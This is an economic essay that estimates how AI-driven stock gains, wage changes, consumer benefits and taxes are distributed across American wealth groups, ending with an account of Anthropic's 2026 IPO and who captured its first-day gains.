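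Consumption depends heavily on the assumption about skills. At the same level of automation, it is 0.61 if AI pushes workers down the skill ladder and 1.16 if it helps them up. Without automation it is 1.25. Even widespread retraining does not fully restore consumption, because replacing obsolete equipment still absorbs a large part of output.

Ownership has a much smaller effect on total consumption. When Bayraktar raised the share of automation profits that stays with the country's own households from zero to 60%, consumption rose only about 1.5%. But the model distributes those profits in proportion to existing wealth, so this result does not show what would happen if poorer households owned more.

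No one has measured AI's effect on retraining or obsolescence well enough to choose between the cases. Bayraktar places the United States close to the boundary between them, using numbers he describes as inputs rather than estimates. He also sets households' discount rate at 15% to keep the computation stable, and says this is not an estimate of people's year-to-year impatience. The paper is most useful for showing which facts would determine which case applies.

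### Could capital take nearly all income?

Trammell and Patel go much further, arguing that once AI and robots can do all work, capital's share of income will approach 100%. They start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. But if robots can use the hammers and build more robots, a shortage of workers would no longer push down the return on capital.

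If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be as unequal as ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the American income Gini at 42 now and the wealth Gini at 75. They expect the income Gini to pass 75, because houses make up about half of the poorer half's wealth and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Their illustrative figure is 95, compared with a recorded high of 63 in South Africa in 2014. After that, families that save more or get into better investments would keep growing richer relative to the rest, with no rise in wages to slow this. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could prevent it.

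Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the responses in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) tries to state them. He accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a good deal, but points out that the share need not reach 100%. For it to get there, capital would have to grow without limit relative to labour, unless machines became perfect substitutes for people in every task. Capital would grow that way only if its return stayed above what savers require plus the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, however much capital there was.

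A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Take the case above with an elasticity of 2, and let the return before depreciation start at 11.5%, as in Moll and colleagues' model. If *k* is capital per worker as a multiple of today's level, the return becomes

$$11.5\%\times\left(0.4+\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

As capital per worker (*k*) grows, the return on capital falls towards a floor of 4.6%. If savers want 4% a year and equipment loses 5% of its value a year, investment stops paying once the return drops to 9%. By then, capital per worker has grown about two and a half times, and capital's share of income has risen from 40% to about 51%. For capital to keep growing for ever, AI would also have to make it about twice as productive, which would lift the floor above 9%.

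Albrecht adds that fast progress raises this hurdle, because each new generation of chips lowers the value of the old one and investors need compensation for the loss. If equipment lost 20% of its value each year, capital would have to become more than five times as productive. Part of the capital share would also go to replacing outdated machines, so nobody could spend it as income.

Land is another limit, because robots and data centres need sites and energy. If these run short, each new machine adds less output. This gives workers limited protection, because the income from scarce land goes to landowners. Trammell and Patel expect land to become more valuable if solar panels and robot factories spread over much of it, and they note that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

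Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also find that the owners of capital do not necessarily receive all national income, even when machines eventually take over every task. They derive a condition that determines whether capital owners receive all of it, and they favour a tax-funded basic income where that happens.

The argument over remedies depends on whether savers need higher returns to supply more capital, the assumption that also drives the results of Moll and colleagues. Albrecht uses a fixed required return as his long-run benchmark. In that case workers eventually receive the gains from automation, and a tax on capital hurts them because investors invest less until the after-tax return recovers. If savers need ever higher returns to supply more capital, as Moll and colleagues argue, owners keep more of the gain and also bear more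 of the tax. The evidence for rising returns on private wealth slightly favours Moll and colleagues, but it covers 40 years in which other things changed too.

An intermediate outcome, with capital taking perhaps 50% to 70% of income, requires far less than Trammell and Patel's endpoint but would still be a huge change. At today's output, a fall in the American business labour share from 54% to 40% would move about $3 trillion a year from workers to owners.

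### Buying AI shares as insurance

Someone who fears this could buy shares in the companies that would gain. *Hedging the Singularity* (Andrew Chen, 2026) works out what happens to share prices when many people do. The "singularity" is a sudden jump in what AI can produce that also takes away ordinary households' income. Shares in listed AI companies would pay out more just when those households had lost their wages. The insurance is only partial, because households cannot buy founders' stakes, shares in private companies, or companies that do not exist yet. Since so little of this insurance is for sale, investors bid up the price of the listed AI shares.

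In Chen's main example, total output jumps 50% but ordinary households' share of it halves, so they consume 25% less. Given their risk aversion in the model, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them as before. Dividends from listed AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise 20%. If there is a 1% chance of this each year, investors pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for others. If the chance is 0.1%, they pay 10.4 and 9.8 times. Chen estimates that most of the gap would vanish if households could also buy the restricted shares.

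Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, says in a preface that AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. He also warns that one result, about when households would rather block AI altogether, is incorrect as written. The share price figures don't depend on it. A greater weakness is that one typical household represents everybody in the model, so it cannot show who could afford the insurance. If AI shares tripled in value, the renter would need between $36,000 and $54,000 of them to offset the lifelong 10% pay cut considered earlier, and she has $20,000 in total.

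Shares that protect against AI have so far earned more than others, although they should earn less on average because people normally pay for insurance. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to several hundred AI models. They ranked American shares by how strongly they tended to rise in weeks of fast growth. The most exposed fifth earned 0.604% a week more than the least exposed fifth, or over 30% a year.

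This counts against the insurance theory but does not refute it, because the data run only from January 2024 to April 2026. If investors grew more worried or more optimistic about AI during that period, they would have bid up the price of the insurance, giving its owners high returns. Borri and colleagues acknowledge that changing expectations could explain their result.

Share prices can also rise because of who is saving. Hyland and Khemka (2026), in *The Inequality Multiplier*, consider a fund with $100 that must keep 80% in shares and 20% in bonds. A rich client adds $1. If nobody issues new shares, the fund puts the dollar into bonds, which now total $21. To get back to 80%, its $80 of shares must be worth $84, so the fund tries to buy more until the price has risen by 5%. In their model, calibrated to the United States, rules like this roughly double the effect of such shocks on wealth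 inequality. If AI profits go mainly to people who save most of them, part of the money will push up the price of shares they already own. Traders who buy when shares look cheap and sell when they look expensive weaken the effect, but do not remove it in the paper's tests.

### Faster growth and interest rates

Faster growth tends to raise interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. The standard formula for the interest rate after inflation, which economists trace to Frank Ramsey, is

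$$r=\rho+\theta g$$

where *g* is the growth rate of the economy and *ρ* and *θ* have the same meanings as before. Economists commonly set *θ* between 1 and 2. If AI raised yearly growth from 2% to 4%, the interest rate would rise by two to four percentage points. The formula is a better guide to the direction than to the level, because it usually predicts higher rates than savers actually get.

Other forces push interest rates down. Richer households save more, which lowers rates in Hyland and Khemka's model, and workers who fear for their jobs may save more too. In the fuller version of Moll and colleagues' model, automation widens the gap between the returns on risky and safe assets, and the safe rate can rise or fall.

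Higher interest rates can lower share prices even when profits are growing. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by *r* − *g*. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 2 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 5% and a share costs 33 times its dividend. If growth doubles to 4%, the interest rate rises to 9% and the share costs only 20 times its dividend. The price drops by 40% immediately, and even with faster dividend growth it takes about 26 years to overtake the price the share would have had at 2% growth. Trammell and Patel also say that share prices may fall while dividends rise. Shares in a company whose profits grew much faster than the economy could still rise in price.

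### What higher rates do to different households

The table shows what happens if long-term interest rates rise by two percentage points and stay there.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a $1,000 ten-year bond paying 4%, when rates go from 4% to 6% | $1,000 | $853 |
| Value of a $1,000 thirty-year bond, with the same change | $1,000 | $725 |
| Monthly payment on a new $300,000 thirty-year mortgage, from 6% to 8% | $1,799 | $2,201 |
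| Value today of $1 of profit due in 20 years, from 6% to 8% | 31 cents | 21 cents |

If interest rates rose, a retired couple's long-term bonds would lose market value but still pay the promised amounts. If the couple had to sell early, they would take the loss. With short-term deposits, they would earn more.

Most American homeowners with a mortgage have fixed the rate for 30 years, so their payments would not change if interest rates rose. In Britain, where people typically fix for two to five years, many would face higher payments within a few years. For families in the middle of the wealth distribution, whose main asset is often a house, the effect on its price would matter more. A buyer who can afford $1,799 a month could borrow $300,000 at 6% but only about $245,000 at 8%, which would pull prices down. Rising incomes would push prices up, especially where builders cannot easily add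 homes. A family in a region that lost jobs to AI could face higher rates without higher incomes.

Poorer households owe more than they lend, and much of their debt is on credit cards and car loans, so higher rates would soon raise the interest they pay on variable-rate balances and new loans. The rich would lose the most from falling asset values. Hyland and Khemka cite research showing that falling interest rates in past decades raised the value of the long-lived financial assets that wealthy families hold, and higher rates would lower it. The founder's $200 million depends almost entirely on distant profits, so he could lose tens of millions unless investors also expected the company to earn more.

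The renter has the least to lose from lower share prices, because she is still buying. If she saved $200 a month for 35 years, she would have about $148,000 at a return of 3% after inflation and about $227,000 at 5%, provided AI did not put her out of work.

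## Estimating how AI gains spread across households

AI can raise the renter's retirement account and lower her pay in the same year. Finding out whether she comes out ahead means putting both changes into the same units and adding them up. For a wealth group *g*, the sum is

$$G_g=\sum_a s_{g,a}\,\Delta V_a+\Delta W_g+B_g-T_g$$

The first term covers ownership. For each type of asset *a*, such as listed shares or private companies, *s* is the fraction the group owns and *ΔV* is the rise in total value. *ΔW* is the change in the group's wages. *B* is consumer benefit, meaning what AI products and lower prices are worth to people beyond what they pay. *T* is the extra tax the group pays, minus anything extra it gets from the government.

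A rise in share prices happens once, while a pay cut recurs every year, so an estimate that adds them together has to use today's value of future wages and consumer benefits. It should leave out future dividends, because the share price already includes them.

| Term | How well economists know it |
|---|---|
| Shares of each asset, *s* | Estimated from a survey and national totals |
| Rise in listed shares | Measured every trading day |
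| Rise in private companies | Estimated from occasional deals |
| Part of the rise that AI caused | Assumed |
| Change in wages, *ΔW* | Assumed, or taken from a model |
| Consumer benefit, *B* | Estimated from a few surveys |
| Tax, *T* | Rates are known, but not when owners will sell |

### The second quarter of 2026

Household equity rose from $63.3 trillion to $74.0 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. This $10.7 trillion increase was about four-fifths of what all American employees earn in a year, which Duprey puts at $13.5 trillion.

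The total includes shares inside retirement plans, which are spread much more evenly than other stock. The Federal Reserve's *Total Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) and its four companion series for the other wealth groups show these plans growing from $13.0 trillion to $14.3 trillion. (The dollar amounts that Osmonbekov reports imply a total nearer $16 trillion, but the top 1%'s share is about 12% either way.)

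That $1.27 trillion of growth includes bonds and new contributions, but most of it must have come from share prices. Household equity rose 17% in the quarter, so a plan with 60% of its money in shares would have gained about 10%, and the plans grew by 9.8%. Counting all of it as stock gains leaves $9.43 trillion for stocks and funds outside the plans.

The top 1% of households held 51% of those stocks and funds. The 40% of households just below the top 10% held 11.4%, according to FRED, slightly more than the one-tenth estimated earlier. The bottom half held about 0.6%, which leaves 37% for the rest of the top 10%. The table applies these shares to the $9.43 trillion and adds each group's actual growth in retirement plans.

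| Wealth group | Stocks and funds | Retirement plans | Share of total gain | Gain per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $2.36 trillion | $0.02 trillion | 22% | $17.4 million |
| Next 0.9% | $2.45 trillion | $0.12 trillion | 24% | $2.1 million |
| Next 9% | $3.49 trillion | $0.50 trillion | 37% | $324,000 |
| Next 40% | $1.08 trillion | $0.56 trillion | 15% | $29,900 |
| Bottom 50% | $0.05 trillion | $0.07 trillion | 1% | $1,800 |

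The top 1% received 46% of the $10.7 trillion gain. Applying their 51% share to the whole amount would have overstated their gain by $500 billion. The same method would have halved the estimate for the bottom 50%, because most of that group's gain was in retirement plans.

The $1,800 average includes the many households that own no stock and gained nothing. The split also counts the holdings of non-profit organisations as household holdings.

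The bottom half's share of stock appeared earlier as both 1.1% and 0.6% because the Federal Reserve revised its estimate, not because poorer households sold half their shares. The 1.1% came from the June edition of the accounts. The September edition, in the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026), puts the group's holdings at $314 billion in the first quarter, already about 0.6% of the total, and $374 billion in the second.

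### How much of the rise was due to AI

Nobody has measured how much of the second-quarter rise in household equity came from AI, but subtracting the gains that would probably have happened anyway gives a rough ceiling. Household equity had fallen by $1.2 trillion in the first quarter, so some of the rise was a recovery. Share prices have also tended to rise by around 2% a quarter over the long run, which would be $1.3 trillion. Subtracting both leaves about $8.2 trillion, or roughly three-quarters of the increase.

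AI's contribution could be well below that, because other good news also raises share prices. Going by the index figures in Peck and Phillips, the S&P 500 rose about 10% in the first half of 2026, while household equity rose about 15%. The Fed's total also covers smaller listed companies, foreign shares and private corporations, which may account for the difference.

If AI caused half the rise, every amount in the table halves. The percentages stay the same only if AI shares are spread across households like other shares, and the Fed's accounts don't show whether they are.

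### Three scenarios

The next table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. Each scenario starts with a $10.7 trillion gain for American households, all of it due to AI.

In the first, all of the gain is in listed shares and retirement plans, and it divides as in the second quarter. (The Fed's category includes some closely held corporations, so this slightly overstates how concentrated listed shares are.)

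In the second, half the gain is in private companies. Good data on who owns them are scarce, so the split is an assumption: 65% to the top 0.1%, 25% to the next 0.9%, 10% to the next 9% and nothing to anyone else.

The third scenario repeats the first, but wages also fall by 5% for ten years. It assumes that 30% of wages go to the bottom half of households, 42% to the next 40%, 21% to the next 9%, 5% to the next 0.9% and 2% to the top 0.1%. The average household in the bottom half therefore earns $59,000 a year in wages. Lost wages are discounted to present value at 3%.

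| Wealth group, gain or loss per household | All in listed shares | Half in private companies | Listed gains and a 5% fall in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | +$17.4 million | +$34.1 million | +$16.5 million |
| Next 0.9% | +$2.1 million | +$2.1 million | +$1.9 million |
| Next 9% | +$324,000 | +$206,000 | +$226,000 |
| Next 40% | +$29,900 | +$14,900 | −$14,300 |
| Bottom 50% | +$1,800 | +$900 | −$23,400 |
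| Top 1%'s share of the net gain | 46% | 68% | 92% |

Wages matter most for nine-tenths of households. Moving half the gain into private companies costs the average household in the bottom half about $900, while a 5% pay cut costs it about $25,000. A pay cut of 0.4% over the ten years would cancel that household's gain from the largest quarterly rise in wealth on record. It would take a pay cut of 3.4% to cancel the gain for the next 40% of households, and about 16% for the next 9%.

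Private gains matter most for the top 0.1%, whose total gain doubles when they are included. The ownership split used to allocate them is a guess, but the top 1% would still receive 58% of total gains if they got only 70% of the private gains, and 73% if they got all of them.

A 5% fall in pay would save employers $674 billion a year. If all of that became profit, corporation tax took 21%, and investors valued the after-tax profit at 20 times its yearly amount, the companies would be worth about $10.7 trillion more. The third column therefore shows roughly what happens if the whole rise in share prices comes from investors expecting money to move from pay to profit. Investors who pay 20 times profit expect the saving to last much longer than ten years, so if they are right, workers lose more than the table shows.

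AI could also make workers more productive and raise their pay. If pay rose by 5% for ten years, the average household in the bottom half would gain about $27,000 in total, nearly all of it from wages. In the main AI scenario of Rockall and colleagues, low-paid workers gain while well-paid workers lose. Stock market data can't tell us which of these outcomes to expect.

### Consumer benefit

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products. If AI follows the same pattern, the tables above leave out most of the gain.

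His estimate depends on how much of the value an innovator captures at first, and on how quickly competitors erode it. Suppose an invention saves the economy a fixed amount every year for ever. The innovator initially keeps a fraction *c* of the saving as profit, and this profit shrinks at a yearly rate *λ*. With a discount rate *d*, the innovator's share of the total value is

$$\frac{c\,d}{d+\lambda}$$

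Nordhaus put *c* at about 7% and *λ* at about 20% a year. With a discount rate of 9%, the formula gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, which is 2.2%.

AI companies may keep more of the value they create. Nvidia spends only 25 cents of each dollar of sales on making and supplying its products, which suggests that one part of the industry captures a lot of the value at first. If AI companies as a whole started with 25% of the value and lost a tenth of their share each year, their overall share would be about 12%. For owners to keep half, the companies would need to start with about 60% and lose only 2% of their share each year, which would take a lasting monopoly.

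The ratio also gives an estimate of AI's total value based on the stock market. If $10.7 trillion is 2.2% of AI's value, the total is $486 trillion in today's money. World output is around $120 trillion a year, so, at a discount rate of 4% after growth, AI would have to raise output permanently by about 16% to be worth that much. If AI raised world output by only 5%, the total would be $150 trillion and American shareholders would have captured 7%. In both cases, over nine-tenths of the value would go to others, much of it to people outside the United States.

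Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis asked Americans how much money they would need to go without generative AI for a month. Users' average answer was $98, which came to about $97 billion for all users over 2024. The main AI companies earned about $7 billion in American revenue from these products that year. This seems to fit Nordhaus's pattern, although revenue is not profit, and people can misjudge the value of something they have never had to give up.

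A household with one such user would get $1,176 of benefit a year, or about $10,000 over ten years. That is more than five times the bottom half's average stock gain, but two-fifths of what a 5% pay cut would cost. Many poorer households don't use AI, and the benefit isn't cash that can go toward rent.

Lower prices would reach more people. Duprey reports that the average household spent $78,535 in 2024, so a 1% fall in prices would save it about $785 a year. But the two largest categories of spending are housing, at about $4 trillion a year, and health care, at about $3.9 trillion. AI can do little about the scarcity of land in popular cities. It could cut the cost of hospital administration, but the renter works in hospital billing, and part of what patients saved would come from no longer paying her salary.

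Nordhaus's ratio is limited because it measures how new value is divided, while some profits come from wages that companies no longer pay. A technology can greatly benefit consumers as a group and still leave millions of them worse off as workers. In the model of Moll and colleagues, the average wage fell even though automation made the economy grow.

### Buyers and sellers

The scenarios count every rise in share prices as a gain to the people who own the shares. Fagereng, Gomez and Moll, with three colleagues, challenged this in a study called *Asset-Price Redistribution*, which used records of financial transactions in Norway from 1994 to 2019. They asked what happens when prices rise but the dividends behind them stay the same. In that case, a household benefits only if it sells:

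$$\text{gain}=\sum_t\frac{(\text{shares sold}_t-\text{shares bought}_t)\times\text{price rise}}{(1+r)^t}$$

Someone who holds shares for life and lives on the dividends gets the same income as before. Sellers gain because buyers pay more for the same dividends.

Suppose all shares rise from $100 to $117, about the same percentage as in the second quarter, and stay $17 higher than they would have been. A retired couple owns 1,000 shares and sells 50 a year for 20 years. On paper they gain $17,000, but they receive it as an extra $850 a year, which is worth about $12,650 today at a discount rate of 3%.

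The renter owns 200 shares and buys 24 more each year for 35 years. The higher share price adds $3,400 to her account, but it also makes her future purchases cost an extra $408 a year, or about $8,800 in today's money. When she retires and sells all her shares over 20 years, the higher price brings in about $4,700 more, also in today's money. She ends up about $4,100 worse off, although wealth statistics show a $3,400 gain.

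Fagereng and colleagues found that rising asset prices in Norway moved large sums from the young to the old and from poorer people to richer ones. People selling investments in the United States today look similar to those who gained in Norway. Peck and Phillips report that, in data from more than 20 million JPMorgan Chase accounts, people who take more out of their investments than they put in are twice as common as in 2019. Higher-income people aged 65 and over led the increase.

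How far this applies to AI depends on why prices rose. If investors correctly expect higher profits, owners will receive higher dividends, so they gain whether or not they sell. The renter then gets her $3,400, and she pays a fair price for the shares she buys later. If investors are simply willing to pay more for the same profits, the gain is a transfer from future buyers.

Falling interest rates raise share prices without changing dividends, and rates fell for much of the period that Fagereng and colleagues studied. The recent boom happened without falling rates. By 1 October 2026, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5.30%, a level rarely reached since 2002. Higher expected profits are therefore the more likely cause, although over-optimism about those profits would have the same effect on share prices until the profits failed to arrive.

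### What owners spend

Some of the gain reaches other people when shareholders spend it. If shareholders spend one cent a year of each dollar gained, as Fed research estimates, the $10.7 trillion would add about $107 billion to yearly spending, or 0.45% of households' disposable income. The effect is small because most of the gain goes to people who already buy nearly everything they want.

Krishna Guha, an economist at Evercore, thinks the effect of wealth on spending is larger. He told Peck and Phillips that wealth effects now drive half of the growth in consumption. At one cent per dollar, the $9.5 trillion rise in household equity in the first half of 2026 would add about $95 billion a year to spending. If spending grows at 5% a year in dollars, that explains about a sixth of the half-year's growth. Explaining half would take about three cents per dollar, which is close to the 3.2 cents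 that Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 by comparing how jobs and pay changed in American counties with more and less stock wealth.

Either way, little of the extra spending reaches the bottom half. If 54% of the extra $107 billion became wages, in line with the labour share, and the bottom half earned 30% of those wages, each of its households would get about $250 a year. At 3.2 cents, each would get about $810. Both figures assume that businesses respond by hiring or paying more. If they are already short of staff or supplies, some of the extra spending raises prices instead, including for people without shares.

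If the total value of shares fell by $10.7 trillion, the same estimates imply that yearly spending would fall by $107 billion to $340 billion. Restaurant workers and builders who had never owned a share would lose income.

### What tax takes

American tax law treats gains differently depending on where the owner keeps the shares and whether she sells them.

An owner who sells shares held in a taxable account for more than a year pays federal tax of 0%, 15% or 20% on the gain, depending on income. People with high incomes pay a further 3.8%, so the top rate is 23.8%. A single person with taxable income below about $49,000 pays no federal tax on the gain.

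If the top 0.1% had sold all the stocks and funds that rose in the second quarter, they would have owed about $4.1 million in tax per household on the $17.4 million gain. But owners sell only a small part of their holdings each year. Americans reported roughly $2 trillion of capital gains in 2021, the record year, which is less than a fifth of the unrealised gain in the second quarter alone.

Delaying a sale reduces the present value of the tax on a gain. An owner with a $1 million gain who sells today owes $238,000. If she sells in 30 years, she still owes $238,000 on that gain, but at a 7% discount rate that is worth only about $31,000 today. She will also owe tax on any later growth.

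If an owner dies without selling, the law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at their value on the date of death, so they owe no tax on the earlier gain when they sell. Robert Avery, Daniel Grodzicki and Kevin Moore, economists at American federal agencies, estimated in 2013 that unrealised gains made up 55% of the value of estates worth more than $100 million.

Estate tax recovers some of this by taking 40% of what a person leaves above $15 million. If the founder in the earlier example died tomorrow, unmarried and without an estate plan, his estate would owe about $75 million. He would owe roughly $45 million if he sold his shares, after the exemption for start-up stock. But people with $200 million usually do plan, and trusts, gifts to charity and bequests to a spouse can cut the estate tax bill a great deal. A couple with $5.5 million, the average for the next 9%, would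 owe no estate tax, so their gain would escape tax altogether.

Borrowing lets an owner spend money without first selling shares. Suppose the founder of a listed company wants $5 million in cash. He could sell $6.56 million of shares and pay $1.56 million in tax, or borrow the $5 million at 7% and pay $350,000 a year in interest. Borrowing is cheaper for about the first four and a half years, and for longer if his shares keep rising. High interest rates make borrowing less attractive than it was a few years ago.

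The renter will pay ordinary income tax on whatever she withdraws from her retirement plan, and the rule that wipes out taxable gains at death doesn't apply to it. But she paid no income tax on the money when she put it in, so if her tax rate is the same in retirement as it is now, the growth is in effect tax-free.

The public's largest claim on AI profits is corporation tax, which companies pay before shareholders receive anything. Share prices reflect profits after this tax, so when they rise because investors expect higher profits, expected tax revenue rises too. Nvidia's tax was about 17% of its pre-tax profit. If other companies paid the same rate, and if the whole $10.7 trillion reflected higher expected profits, the government's expected tax revenue would have risen by about $2.2 trillion in today's money. Spread equally, that is $16,000 for each American household, nearly nine times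 what the average household in the bottom half gained from its own shares.

That money could disappear if the profits came out of wages. Income and payroll taxes take at least a quarter of an average worker's pay, so the $674 billion of wages lost in the third scenario would cost the government about $170 billion a year. Taxing the extra profits at 17% would bring in only about $115 billion. Public budgets would lose $55 billion a year while more people needed help from them.

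## Listing AI companies and opening private markets to small investors

In the scenarios above, moving half of the AI gain into private companies cost the average household in the bottom half about $900 and the average household in the next 40% about $15,000. Policymakers could try to recover some of that loss by getting companies to list earlier, when more of their growth is still to come. They could also let small investors buy into companies that stay private.

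### Why companies stay private longer

The number of companies listed on American stock exchanges fell from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,101 in 2012, 14% fewer than in 1975, according to *The U.S. Listing Gap* (2017) by Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz. They calculated that the United States should have had over 5,000 more, based on countries with similar incomes and investor protection. Unusually frequent delistings, mostly through acquisitions, explained 46% of the gap, and a shortage of new listings explained the rest. The decline began several years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made accounting more expensive for listed companies and is often blamed for the drop in listings.

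Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa, in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020), point to a 1996 law that overrode state securities rules for most private sales of shares. Before then, a start-up raising money from investors in 20 states could face 20 sets of rules. The law also created the exception that lets funds for "qualified purchasers" have more than 100 investors. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that after 1996, late-stage start-ups, which need distant investors, became more likely to raise money from other states relative to younger start-ups, which raise money mostly close to home.

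Congress loosened the rules again in 2012. Until then, a private company had to publish its accounts once it had 500 shareholders, a limit that helped push Google to list in 2004. Congress raised the limit to 2,000 and stopped counting staff who receive shares as pay. Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, would have passed the old limit long before it listed.

Ewens and Farre-Mensa think many founders stay private because they want to keep control and competition among investors gives them the bargaining power to do so, not because the IPO market is broken. If so, making a listing cheaper will persuade only some companies to go public. The 2012 law also simplified listing for smaller companies, and Michael Dambra, Laura Field and Matthew Gustafson estimated in 2015 that it led to 21 extra IPOs a year. IPOs had fallen from an average of 310 a year between 1980 and 2000 to 99 a year from 2001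 to 2012, so the estimated increase is about a tenth of the drop.

Congress could instead make it harder for companies to stay private. The 2,000 limit counts a fund as one shareholder, however many people invest in it. If the law counted each fund's investors, more of the largest private companies would have to publish accounts, and they would lose one reason to avoid the stock exchange.

Companies can now raise as much money from private investors as from the stock market. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising $122 billion privately in March 2026. That is more than any company has raised in an IPO.

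### Anthropic's first day

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had marketed its shares at $70 to $78 but priced them at $83, which valued the company at $1.49 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). That value is "fully diluted", so it includes shares that staff and others are entitled to but have not yet received. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares and raised roughly $81 billion, the most of any IPO (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The public could therefore buy about 5.5% of the company.

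The banks running the sale then sold 15% more shares at the same price. Companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately, also at $83. Outsiders bought about 8% of Anthropic through these sales.

Cost was hardly an obstacle to listing. The banks charged 0.676% of the main sale, whereas they usually take 7% of a medium-sized IPO.

Before an IPO, the banks choose who may buy at the offer price, and small investors usually get 5% to 10% of the shares. Anthropic expected to give them up to 20%, according to ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026). They received about 15%, according to *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026) from Yicai, a Chinese financial news service. That is about 147 million shares, worth $12 billion at the offer price.

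Demand far exceeded supply. CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that more than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that applied received nothing, and that European investors did especially badly. An executive at Robinhood, an app-based broker, said every customer who wanted shares got at least one. A single share gained $14.17 on the first day.

People without an allocation had to wait for trading to begin to buy shares. The first trade was at $111.50, and the price dropped to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). By the close, someone who bought at the opening price had lost 13%, while someone with an allocation had gained 17%.

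At the closing price of $97.17, the gain of $14.17 a share divides as follows.

| Owner | Shares | First-day gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small investors in the IPO | 147 million | $2.1 billion |
| Institutions in the IPO | 833 million | $11.8 billion |
| Buyers of the banks' extra shares | 147 million | $2.1 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and other private buyers | 313 million | $4.4 billion |
| Founders, staff and earlier investors | 16.5 billion | $234 billion |

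The first four rows add up to about $20 billion, the same total as in Tully (2026), *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida economist who has studied IPOs for decades, calls this "money left on the table" because Anthropic could have raised that much more by selling at the closing price. New buyers gained at the expense of the existing owners, who still received 92% of the day's rise.

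Giving small investors more of the shares might not increase their gain by much. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, argues that individuals are less sensitive to price, so banks can set a higher offer price when they rely on individual buyers (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). A higher price would leave a smaller first-day gain for everybody.

The co-founders sold 23.6 million shares in Anthropic's IPO and the company issued nearly all of the rest, so the sale was mostly not the "cashout for Wall Street" that David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, had called it beforehand. Sales by existing owners will matter more from now on. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Employees held about 2.9 billion shares and options (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and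 billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). A tenth of that would be roughly twice what small investors received in the IPO, although staff can't yet sell shares they have not fully earned.

### How much growth came before the listing

Private investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 (GIC, *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation*, 2025). The value rose to $380 billion in February 2026 and about $965 billion in May, according to the broker IG (2026). The table shows what $100 invested at each stage was worth when the market closed on 19 November. It accounts for the new shares Anthropic sold to investors in between, but not for new shares given to staff, so the early figures are somewhat too high.

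| Bought | Value of the company | $100 became |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, privately | $183 billion | $760 |
| February 2026, privately | $380 billion | $400 |
| May 2026, privately | $965 billion | $168 |
| November 2026, at the offer price | $1.49 trillion | $117 |
| November 2026, at the opening trade | $2.0 trillion | $87 |

Anthropic had raised about $129 billion before the IPO and received about $105 billion from the main sale and the private sale alongside it. Subtracting both amounts from $1.49 trillion leaves a gain of roughly $1.25 trillion that built up before the public could buy shares. Cameron describes one venture fund whose $435 million investment is now worth about $7 billion.

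Anthropic would have to be worth about $9.7 trillion, more than twice Nvidia's value after its record day, for people who bought shares at $83 to match the return that September 2025 investors had made by the IPO. An ordinary return of 8% a year for ten years would require a value of about $3.2 trillion in 2036, assuming the company pays no dividends and issues no more shares. If investors then valued it at 25 times yearly profit, it would need to earn about $129 billion a year, around half of what Nvidia earns now.

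Public investors captured far more of the growth of older technology companies. Amazon listed in 1997, three years after its founding, at a value of about $440 million, and it is now worth more than $2 trillion. But its early shareholders took the kind of risk that venture funds take today. Many other internet companies that listed in those years went bankrupt, and small investors lost money on them. Earlier listing would expose the public to more failures as well as more successes.

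Some of Anthropic's early gain did reach ordinary savers. Amazon and Google will each own more than 5% of the company once their investments convert into shares, according to FitzGerald (2026), in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*. The renter's $20,000 index fund therefore contains roughly $55 of Anthropic, up from less than $20 at the September 2025 valuation. In Britain, several investment trusts (listed companies that own shares in other companies) held Anthropic before the IPO, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. Anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in those trusts.

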